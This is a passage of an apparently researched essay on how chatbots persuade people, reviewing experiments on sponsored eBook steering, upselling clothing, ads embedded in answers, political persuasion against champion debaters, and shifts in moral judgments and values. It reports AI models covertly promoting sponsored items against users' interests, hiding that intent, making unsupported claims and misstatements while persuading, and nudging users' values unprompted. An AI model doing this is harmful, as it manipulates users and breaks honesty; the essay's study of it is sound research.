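Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The warning and labels lowered its success by less than 6 points, which could also be due to chance. Most people in that group said they hadn't noticed any steering, although the researchers had told them to expect it. Perhaps they saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the chatbot's advice.

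The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often explained how well it suited the reader's tastes. They also made the alternatives less appealing, either by attaching warnings to them or by describing them flatly. Conversations in which the chatbot did more of this were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. However, the models chose their own tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. An ordinary advertiser can praise its own product but can't write the descriptions of its competitors' products.

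When a sponsor's interests conflicted with a user's, all five models in the experiment followed the instruction to promote the sponsored book, with no significant differences between them. They seldom told outright lies, such as inventing an award, but they often made claims about a book's reputation that nothing in the catalogue supported. They also hid their intentions when told to, and fewer than one person in ten could then correctly identify the promoted books.

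### A different book, wanted about as much

After people had chosen a book, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Nearly two thirds took the dollar, which suggests that most of them didn't care much about the book they had picked.

The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, who would readily have given up a book they had merely been talked into. But people would also have kept their books at similar rates if the sponsored book was about as good as the others, which is likely because all five closely matched the same request and the sponsored one was picked at random.

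A small change in how much a reader wants one book can change which book she takes. Suppose she would pay $1.10 for her favorite of the five books and $1.08, $1.06, $1.04 and $1.02 for the others, and the sponsored book is the one she values at $1.02. If the chatbot's praise raises that to $1.12, she will choose the sponsored book. But she is hardly more likely to turn down the dollar, because she values this book only 2 cents more than the one she would otherwise have chosen.

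This also explains how the chatbot could be so much more effective than an advertisement. In the logistic model, going from 20% to 61.2% takes a push of about 1.8, compared with 0.1 for the coffee advertisement. But the size of a push is relative to everything else that affects the choice, and little else affects a choice among five nearly equal books. The same praise would be a far smaller push for a reader who already had a favourite author, and smaller still for a voter who already had a favourite party.

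The chatbots may have made people want their books slightly more. About 38% of people kept their book in the three groups where the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with about 32% in the other two, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But this evidence is weak, because the researchers did not plan the comparison and recruited two of the three persuasion groups about two weeks after everyone else. The increase is also small compared with the change in which books people chose.

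The researchers then told everyone which books they had promoted and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion group and by only about 1 point in the search group. Finding out about the steering put some people off, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. This is close to Crisp's test of autonomy, which is whether a person would still accept a desire if she knew where it came from. Most people passed, although some of them had chosen a book the chatbot hadn't promoted.

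The chatbot changed people's choices, which is what a bookseller pays for, but there is no sign that it changed their preferences. Someone who had gained a taste for historical novels would choose more of them later, without any steering, but the experiment ended after one book. People in the persuasion groups were also no more confident than the others that their book would suit them.

The experiment didn't include a human bookseller with the same instructions, so it can't show that AI sells better than a person. It also can't show how well a chatbot would sell a car or a pension, where a bad choice is expensive and people have more reason to check what they hear.

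### Spending more for the same quality

A chatbot does a shopper little harm by redirecting her between similar books, but steering her towards more expensive products is worse. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some asked ChatGPT or Google's Gemini for advice, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

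People who used AI spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the version instructed to steer people, averaging more than €1, or about 7% of the budget. The products they bought had customer ratings similar to everyone else's. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, especially for clothes, but they give no sign that people got better products for the extra money.

The chatbot users reported less trust than the people who used search, and found the task harder, so trust in the AI doesn't explain why they spent more. Zac and Gal think the main reason is that Amazon's search favours bestsellers while chatbots favour well-known brands, which often cost more. If so, the chatbot worked partly by changing which products people were offered, much as moving to another state does.

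The steering version also used slightly warmer language. It told one person who wanted a black T-shirt that a better one might save money in the long run. Such steering is hard to notice or regulate, partly because the advice may be true and a friend might say the same.

### Advertisements inside the answer

A chatbot can also advertise to people who aren't shopping. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that identifies the topic of a conversation, builds a profile of the user from earlier messages, looks for a relevant product and works it into the answer. Someone who asks for a diet plan, for example, might get one that recommends a particular calorie-counting app.

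Tang and Shin, who worked on this chatbot, had each of 179 people do everyday tasks with a version that had no advertisements, hidden ones or labelled ones. Half of the people who got labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many of the tasks, but many users preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful.

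Many participants also said that the chatbot had influenced their decisions, but this is weaker evidence than the choices people made in the eBook experiments. The study is more informative about attention. People have learned to scroll past banner advertisements, but a recommendation in the middle of useful advice isn't a separate item they can skip. Once they notice the advertising, their opinion of the chatbot can change. According to Meguellati and colleagues' summary of the same research, disclosure made people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive.

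### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

Microsoft began putting advertisements in its chatbot in 2023. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of conversations with its chatbot Claude, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

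OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, just after the Cyber Monday sales, the company's finance chief said the advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year. The rate before the holiday period was $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even the higher figure is only about 0.2% of the world's advertising spending, or $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

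These advertisements are much less ambitious than the chatbot in the eBook experiments. A language model reads the conversation, including how the person's aims develop over several messages, to suggest suitable advertisements. An auction then helps decide which one appears, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. But this system is separate from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that answers will stay independent of advertising and says that the advertisements have had no effect on its measures of users' trust.

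If OpenAI keeps that promise, it is selling conventional advertisements with better targeting. The closest comparison in the eBook experiments is then the chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first, which barely affected what people chose. Tang and Shin think putting personalized advertisements into the answers is "just a step away". The eBook results might tempt a company to take that step, but the fall in trust after disclosure is a reason not to.

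We don't know how well the current advertisements in ChatGPT work. The price of showing one to a thousand people fell from $60 to $25 within weeks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*). That is still 2.5 cents per view, five times the price in Lewis and Rao's example of an online advertisement. In August, advertising agencies complained that they weren't seeing results (MediaPost, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*). Revenue has grown quickly since then, but advertisers have often spent heavily without knowing whether their advertising worked.

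People may already buy a lot on the advice of chatbots without any advertising. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, cites a survey in which 57.5% of American adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. Just as many said that a chatbot had put them off a purchase. These figures sound high partly because they cover everything a person has ever asked. If each shopping conversation had only a 2% chance of leading to a purchase, then after 42 of them the chance of at least one would be

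1 − 0.98⁴² ≈ 57%.

Tannenbaum, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, also examined records of 67 real conversations about purchases. The chatbot suggested products or places to buy them in 52 of the conversations, but no user later reported buying anything. Most of the conversations stopped after the advice, so the records can't show how often chatbots change what people buy.

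## What conversations with AI do to opinions, giving and moral judgments

A chatbot can steer readers between similar eBooks because they hardly care which one they get. People care more about taxes or immigration, and many already have an opinion. Researchers have tested how language models affect people's political opinions, donations and moral judgments, and only the tests of moral judgments come close to testing values.

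### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the versions of the AI shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

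Some people read a 200-word message by the AI instead of talking to it. Conversation shifted opinions more than the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, so the message alone must have shifted them by about 7 points. The 2016 campaign advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved people's rating of a candidate by only about 1 point on the same 0 to 100 scale. Conversation therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between AI and political advertising in these figures. The rest probably arises because few people have a settled view on most of the 707 policy questions in the AI study, whereas nearly everyone had one on the candidates of 2016.

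The researchers varied many features of the AI to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

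The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one predicted to change their mind most. This raised a small, publicly downloadable model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest model, and it doesn't seem to need a detailed profile of its audience either, although people often worry most about such profiles.

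Telling the model to use facts worked better than any other instruction. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing, the method of exchanging personal stories on the doorstep, worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Stories had worked better than arguments for Kalla and Broockman's human canvassers, but a language model has no personal experiences to recount. Those canvassers were also trying to reduce prejudice against a group of people, and feelings about a group may respond to stories more than opinions about policy do.

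Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, perhaps because a model that produces as many claims as it can runs out of true ones. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

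### AI against champion debaters

A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The analysis covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions that everyone would argue about, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

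| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

None of the human persuaders did clearly better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. These are large changes, but the debaters had picked questions on which they expected to be persuasive, and most people probably haven't made up their minds on such questions. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

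Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and length had a much clearer effect. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

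So the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. The researchers think what mattered was the number of claims, which predicts success very well across all the groups of persuaders but can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies they were still making fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Human persuaders may therefore get more out of each claim, perhaps because they choose it more carefully. The claims themselves may also matter less than the impression of a well-informed partner who always has an answer, since the researchers randomized only speed and length.

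People were bad at noticing when that impression was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This poses a problem for Mercier's idea of open vigilance. People may be vigilant and still miss false claims, because they can hardly check 37 claims in 15 minutes and have to judge them mostly by how plausible they sound.

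### Signing petitions and giving money

Changing an answer on a scale takes no effort, so it matters whether people also act differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI talk to people in the UK about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

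Instructing the AI to provide facts did a lot to raise support for the petitions, but it was the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the others. Across the eight strategies, effects on support and on signing were not significantly correlated, but this is weak evidence, because with so few strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Stronger evidence is that support rose mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Most of the extra signatures seem to have come from people who already agreed with the petition and needed a push to sign it, rather than from people whose opinions had changed.

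In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a typed conversation with either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The AI was told to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI did better than the fundraisers partly because it persuaded more people to give, by 6 percentage points, and partly because the gifts were larger.

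The fundraisers presumably do better when they can speak and smile. The money was also a bonus people had only just received, which is easier to give away than savings. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so each ten-minute conversation cost about £2 and brought in an extra 21 pence. A charity would need people willing to have the conversation for nothing.

People who give 21 pence more to Save the Children may have come to care more about children, but they may instead have learned that a small gift does some good, or found it awkward to refuse after ten minutes of friendly conversation. If they do care more, they should also give more the next time someone asks.

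### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone who had taken part again. Those who had talked about Save the Children received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 answered the same questions again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up. However, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

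The 2025 experiments had included a follow-up after one month, when between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the same 40% survived every month, as in the standard model of carryover, the share left after ten months would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or a hundredth of one percent. The later follow-up found about 14%, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is about 3%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. People may forget nearly all of the claims and remember one or two, or remember only that they changed their mind.

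A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation is small for any one person, but it could matter in a close referendum. The effects of AI on opinions measured so far start larger than those of advertising and fade in much the same way.

### Eight small wrongs

Two studies from April 2026 report that AI can change people's morals for weeks. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved. After rating a scenario, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again.

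For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change participants' judgments. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven people rated all eight scenarios again about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
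|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People became about 1.5 points stricter or 0.7 points more lenient by the end, and the effect seemed to grow after the conversation. This is surprising because political persuasion loses more than half its effect in a month.

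The study's design could also explain the change in ratings. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where their ratings would tend to move anyway. Suppose someone would give the manager 6.5 on average, but her answer on any one day could be from 5 to 8. If she answers 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and her next answer will probably be lower whatever the chatbot writes. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It doesn't show up in the bottom row of the table, because that row combines high ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise.

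Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control scenarios into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Neither set's ratings changed significantly during the session, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so the immediate effect looks real. Over a few minutes, though, people can remember and repeat their first answer, which leaves little room for regression.

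After two weeks they probably can't, and by then the ratings of control scenarios that had started above 5 had fallen significantly. The ratings the chatbot had lowered did not fall as well, so the difference it had made was shrinking. The researchers nevertheless take the lack of a further fall as evidence that the persuasion lasted. To show that any of the difference remained, they would have to compare the change from the first rating to the third in both sets, but they compare only the first with the second and the second with the third. The two-week effect may be partly or wholly regression to the mean.

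The control conversations were also about a different subject, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a scenario for five minutes. That thinking alone may well move someone away from an extreme first answer.

### A verdict or a value

Even if the changes lasted, they were changes in how people judged particular cases. The chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency by raising points such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. A person who hears that the manager's relative might improve with training can change her belief about the case and judge the manager less harshly, while disapproving of nepotism as much as ever. If her values had changed, she would also judge other cases of favouritism differently, but Teng and colleagues didn't ask about any.

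Their question about punishment comes closest to such a test, and its results were inconsistent. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought fair. When it argued for strictness, there was no clear increase immediately after the conversation, but people wanted more punishment two weeks later (4.25, up from 3.23).

The scenarios were also easy cases to shift. The researchers picked ones that people in an earlier survey had rated near the middle of the scale, with confidence of only about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Many of these people were probably close to indifferent, so a little persuasion could change their judgments a lot. The study doesn't show how much a chatbot could change views that people hold firmly, such as their views on torture.

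### Rules or consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used a stronger design. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned like a *deontologist*, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and one that reasoned like a *utilitarian*, who judges acts by their overall consequences. They randomly assigned each person to one version, so regression to the mean can't explain why the two groups moved apart.

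Everyone judged 20 dilemmas about harming someone. In half of them, the harm does more good than bad, so the two theories disagree. In the other half it doesn't, and both theories reject it. From the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in each half, researchers can calculate two separate scores:

utilitarian score = (share rejected when harm does little good) − (share rejected when harm does more good)

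deontological score = (share rejected when harm does more good) / (1 − utilitarian score).

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts that do little good and 50% of those that do more good has a utilitarian score of 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5) and a deontological score of about 0.83 (0.5 / (1 − 0.4)). The first score measures how much consequences matter to her, and the second measures how often she rejects harm when consequences don't decide her answer.

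In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, with one of the AIs a week later, and alone again two weeks after that. The researchers rescaled the scores so that one unit is about one standard deviation.

| AI and score | Alone | With the AI | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological AI, deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological AI, utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
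| Utilitarian AI, deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian AI, utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each AI raised the score it was meant to raise and had no clear effect on the other. Between 70% and 80% of the change remained after two weeks. These effects are large and are better evidence of lasting moral influence than the Hong Kong study.

But participants discussed the same 20 dilemmas that the researchers later tested them on. Someone who had discussed them with a utilitarian AI could have remembered her decisions two weeks later and repeated them without having become more utilitarian about anything else. Testing her on new dilemmas at the end would have shown whether she had learned a general principle or only remembered her answers to those 20.

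The second study did look for effects beyond the dilemmas. After discussing the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, from abortion rights to conscription. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological AI made people less favourable to nearly all of the policies by raising their deontological scores. The utilitarian AI raised utilitarian scores but had no such effect on any policy. Each estimate for the deontological AI is its effect on the score multiplied by the strength of the association between the score and opposition to the policy. Only the effect on the score comes from a randomized comparison. Religious people, for example, may both score higher and oppose abortion, in which case raising someone's score with a chatbot needn't change her view of abortion.

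The effect, if it is real, is odd because the same people became less favourable to gun restrictions, the death penalty, compulsory vaccination and legal prostitution, and no political movement opposes all four. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-based thinking makes people reluctant to endorse any change that might do wrong. Such general caution about new laws would be closer to a change of values than a verdict on one dilemma would be. They measured the effect just after the conversations, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

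### Following advice without the reasons

Other experiments suggest that people often adopt an AI's moral verdict without adopting its reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice influenced people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, even when it came with no argument. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people trusted human advisers more but followed AI advice on everyday dilemmas just as much. The AI was no more persuasive when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also reports that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still changed their judgments after AI advice.

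Explanations did seem to help an AI influence people in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), in which 165 participants saw moral dilemmas with answers that went against accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as a majority of other people did.

Someone who follows advice without needing a reason is probably treating the adviser as a source of information about the right answer, as she might with a tax question. Her standards can stay the same, but such deference could still have large effects if hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, because their conduct would change for as long as they kept asking.

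### A questionnaire about values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly. They gave 200 American adults a standard questionnaire in which people rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble someone who cares about things like success or helping others. Participants filled in part of it three times, each time after writing advice for a stranger with a dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live.

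Most people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before the second piece of advice, while the rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but all three shifted people towards personal goals and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the summary did. Most of the shift came from people rating values such as achievement and power higher. The shift had gone by the third questionnaire, one short task later, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small remaining effect.

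The conversations probably changed which considerations people had in mind rather than their values, since the shift disappeared within minutes. That can still affect a decision, if someone takes the job before the effect wears off. Models from three companies also shifted people in the same direction without being instructed to, and *Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes this kind of influence. Someone who consults a chatbot about every important decision might be reminded of the same considerations each time.

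### What regular use might do

In all these experiments, people had one session, or a few, with a model they had no particular attachment to. The effects of regular use could be much larger or hardly any larger. If each conversation about a policy permanently shifted an opinion by 1.9 points, ten would shift it by 19, but if the later conversations mostly repeated the first, they might add almost nothing.

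Researchers have followed users for longer, but mainly to learn about their social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier studies of three to twelve weeks. In one, people felt less drawn to a chatbot over time and told it less about themselves. In another, people who spent more time talking to chatbots were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on them, though lonely people may also have more reason to talk to chatbots. Chatbots might greatly influence the values of people who come to depend on them, but probably have little influence on people who lose interest after three weeks.

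*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to the question. It contains more than 30,000 conversational turns from people who talked to persuasive AIs over several sessions, and records how far each session persuaded them. Researchers can use it to see whether a second or third conversation adds to the first. To find out whether regular use changes values, they would also need to randomly assign people to start using a chatbot or go without one, and give both groups a questionnaire like Rahman and colleagues' beforehand and again months later.

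## Whether the advertising evidence limits what AI could do

No published experiment seems to have followed people through months of conversation with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Sceptics therefore turn to a much longer record, that of the firms and campaigns that have paid to influence people for a century. Their argument runs:

1. Advertising is a fair test of how far anyone can persuade people.
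2. Its measured effects are small.
3. An AI would have to use the same channels.
4. So an AI could not shift people's values through those channels.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, come closest to making the whole argument, though they write about elections rather than values. They describe political campaigns and commercial advertising as the most ambitious attempts at mass persuasion, review the evidence that both have small effects, and doubt that AI will upend elections. They think messages mostly fail when they go against people's existing incentives, preferences or values. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult, however widely people use AI. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, mentions two reasons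 the models might add little. People in advertising, campaigning and government have already spent careers refining their methods, and AI-written messages on opposite sides of a question may cancel out.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think trained humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

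The later experiments with expert persuaders are evidence against the idea that persuasion has a limit which humans have nearly reached. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and the best persuader was still 4 points behind the AI. But the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it was held to human speed and length, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much to allow for minor human limits such as impatience. Their prediction remains untested, because nobody in those experiments had to give up more than part of a £1 bonus. It also has little bearing on values, because someone who comes to think that prisons should be kinder or harsher usually gives up nothing.

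### What an advertisement has to work with

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes agreed with the sceptics about short encounters. She knew of no easy way to change many people's minds quickly, and argued that evolution would have selected against people whom strangers could easily manipulate. But she thought existing persuasion was limited mainly by the shortage of time for personal interaction. She compared an AI companion to a charismatic and opinionated husband or wife, who has years to be persuasive.

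Someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour a day spends about 180 hours a year with it, while an advertisement gets a few seconds. But most of those hours will go on recipes, homework and code. The comparison with a spouse is also hard to check. Barnes admits that there is little data on how much partners influence each other, and couples often agree because they chose each other partly for their views.

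*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, disputes the comparison of a persuasive AI to a salesman. It argues that trusting a capable AI will usually be in the user's interest, so the hard part is noticing the rare occasion when its advice is off and caring enough to look into it. I think this is the best reason to doubt that advertising is a fair test. The coffee shopper knows that the makers of brand B want her money, but if a chatbot has been right about her tax return, her rash and her boiler, she has good reason to believe what it tells her next.

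Simon and Altay partly agree. They say that mass persuasion works when people trust the source, which is why nearly everyone quickly accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, but Simon and Altay expect that trust to grow as the models become more accurate. However, people who trust a model on factual questions need not trust it on how to live, such as which religion to follow.

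### Small effects and small doses

The measured effects of advertising on established products are small on average, but they come from the small amounts of advertising that firms find profitable to buy. If doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by 1% or 2%, we can infer very little from that about what a persuader could do with a hundred times as much of someone's attention.

Simon and Altay reply to this with a social media experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. Over eight months, about 1.7 million voters whom the campaigners considered persuadable saw an average of 754 political advertisements each. The effects on whether people voted were small but distinguishable from zero.

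If each advertisement got five seconds of attention, the total was

754 × 5 seconds ≈ 63 minutes,

or more than four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments with expert persuaders, which moved opinions by 13 or 14 points. So the total amount of time can't be what makes the difference. Conversation may be a better use of the time, since the AI can answer the objection a person actually has. The policy questions were also much easier to shift than a voter's behaviour in an election. The experiment is good evidence that repeating short messages achieves little in politics, and it says less about an hour of discussion.

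Repetition can backfire. Simon and Altay describe research in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. An AI that kept repeating the same moral point might drive away users who disliked it, leaving only those who already agreed.

### A channel that nobody could afford to staff

Sceptics are right that an AI that only talks, writes and recommends uses existing channels. But their estimates of small effects come from one of those channels, advertising, and don't show that the others are weak. Soap operas and cable television probably changed norms about family life, and doorstep canvassing has reduced prejudice, with effects lasting months.

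Conversation was always too expensive to use on everyone. Suppose a company wanted to talk to 50 million people for 14 minutes each month. Over a year that would take

50,000,000 × 12 × 14 / 60 = 140 million hours,

or about 78,000 full-time staff working 1,800 hours each. No coffee company could pay for that, and few governments would. Advertising became the usual way to reach millions of people partly because it was cheap, so its record can't tell us what would have happened if personal attention had been cheap too.

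Simon and Altay answer that AI does not reduce the cost of reaching people. They quote Chen and colleagues (2025), who found it much easier to expand traditional campaigning than persuasion by language model. Even a campaign with a very persuasive chatbot needs voters who are willing to talk to it, and in experiments the researchers paid people to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more than skill in mass persuasion.

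This argument is strong for political campaigns, charities and foreign governments, which all have to find an audience, but weak for the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users who come to it with questions, so neither OpenAI nor the model has to find an audience. In 2025 Simon and Altay saw no sign that AI companies would let political parties deliver tailored messages inside their chatbots. That protects users from the parties' messages, but not from any slant in the chatbot's own answers.

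### When persuaders compete

Hayek's defence of advertising depended on many producers pulling consumers in different directions. In the logistic model, if one persuader pushes an undecided person by 0.5 and a rival pushes back by 0.5, her chance of choosing the first persuader's side stays at 50%. Without the rival, it rises to 62%.

Competition between advertisers can't be the main reason advertising experiments find such small effects, though people sometimes say it is. An experiment on brand B compares people who saw B's advertisements with people who didn't, and brand A advertises to both groups. Competition matters more to the broader claim that a century of advertising hasn't changed people's values. Much of that advertising was meant to move customers between similar products, so even very powerful advertising might have had little effect on values overall.

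AI could make persuasion more competitive. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about AI and political power, expects that if everyone had the same AI help with persuasion, more people would compete for influence and power would be spread more evenly. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

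But they also describe how influence could concentrate even when both sides of a dispute use the same AI, because the company that makes it can decide which positions it will argue for. Nyhan and colleagues expect some of AI's largest political effects where a state controls its development and can build official narratives into it. Having several competing companies may not create competition over values either. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots from three companies all shifted people towards personal goals, though nobody had told them to.

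A dominant AI would still compete with human influences such as parents, friends, priests and newspapers. How much they would limit its influence depends on how much time people still spend with them.

The advertising record supports only the conclusion that a persuader will change very few minds if it gets a few seconds with people who don't trust it, on a subject they settled long ago. That covers most AI-written advertisements and posts, but not a trusted adviser that people consult every day. The sceptics' broader conclusion therefore doesn't follow, though this isn't evidence that such an adviser would change many minds.

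### The case for much greater influence

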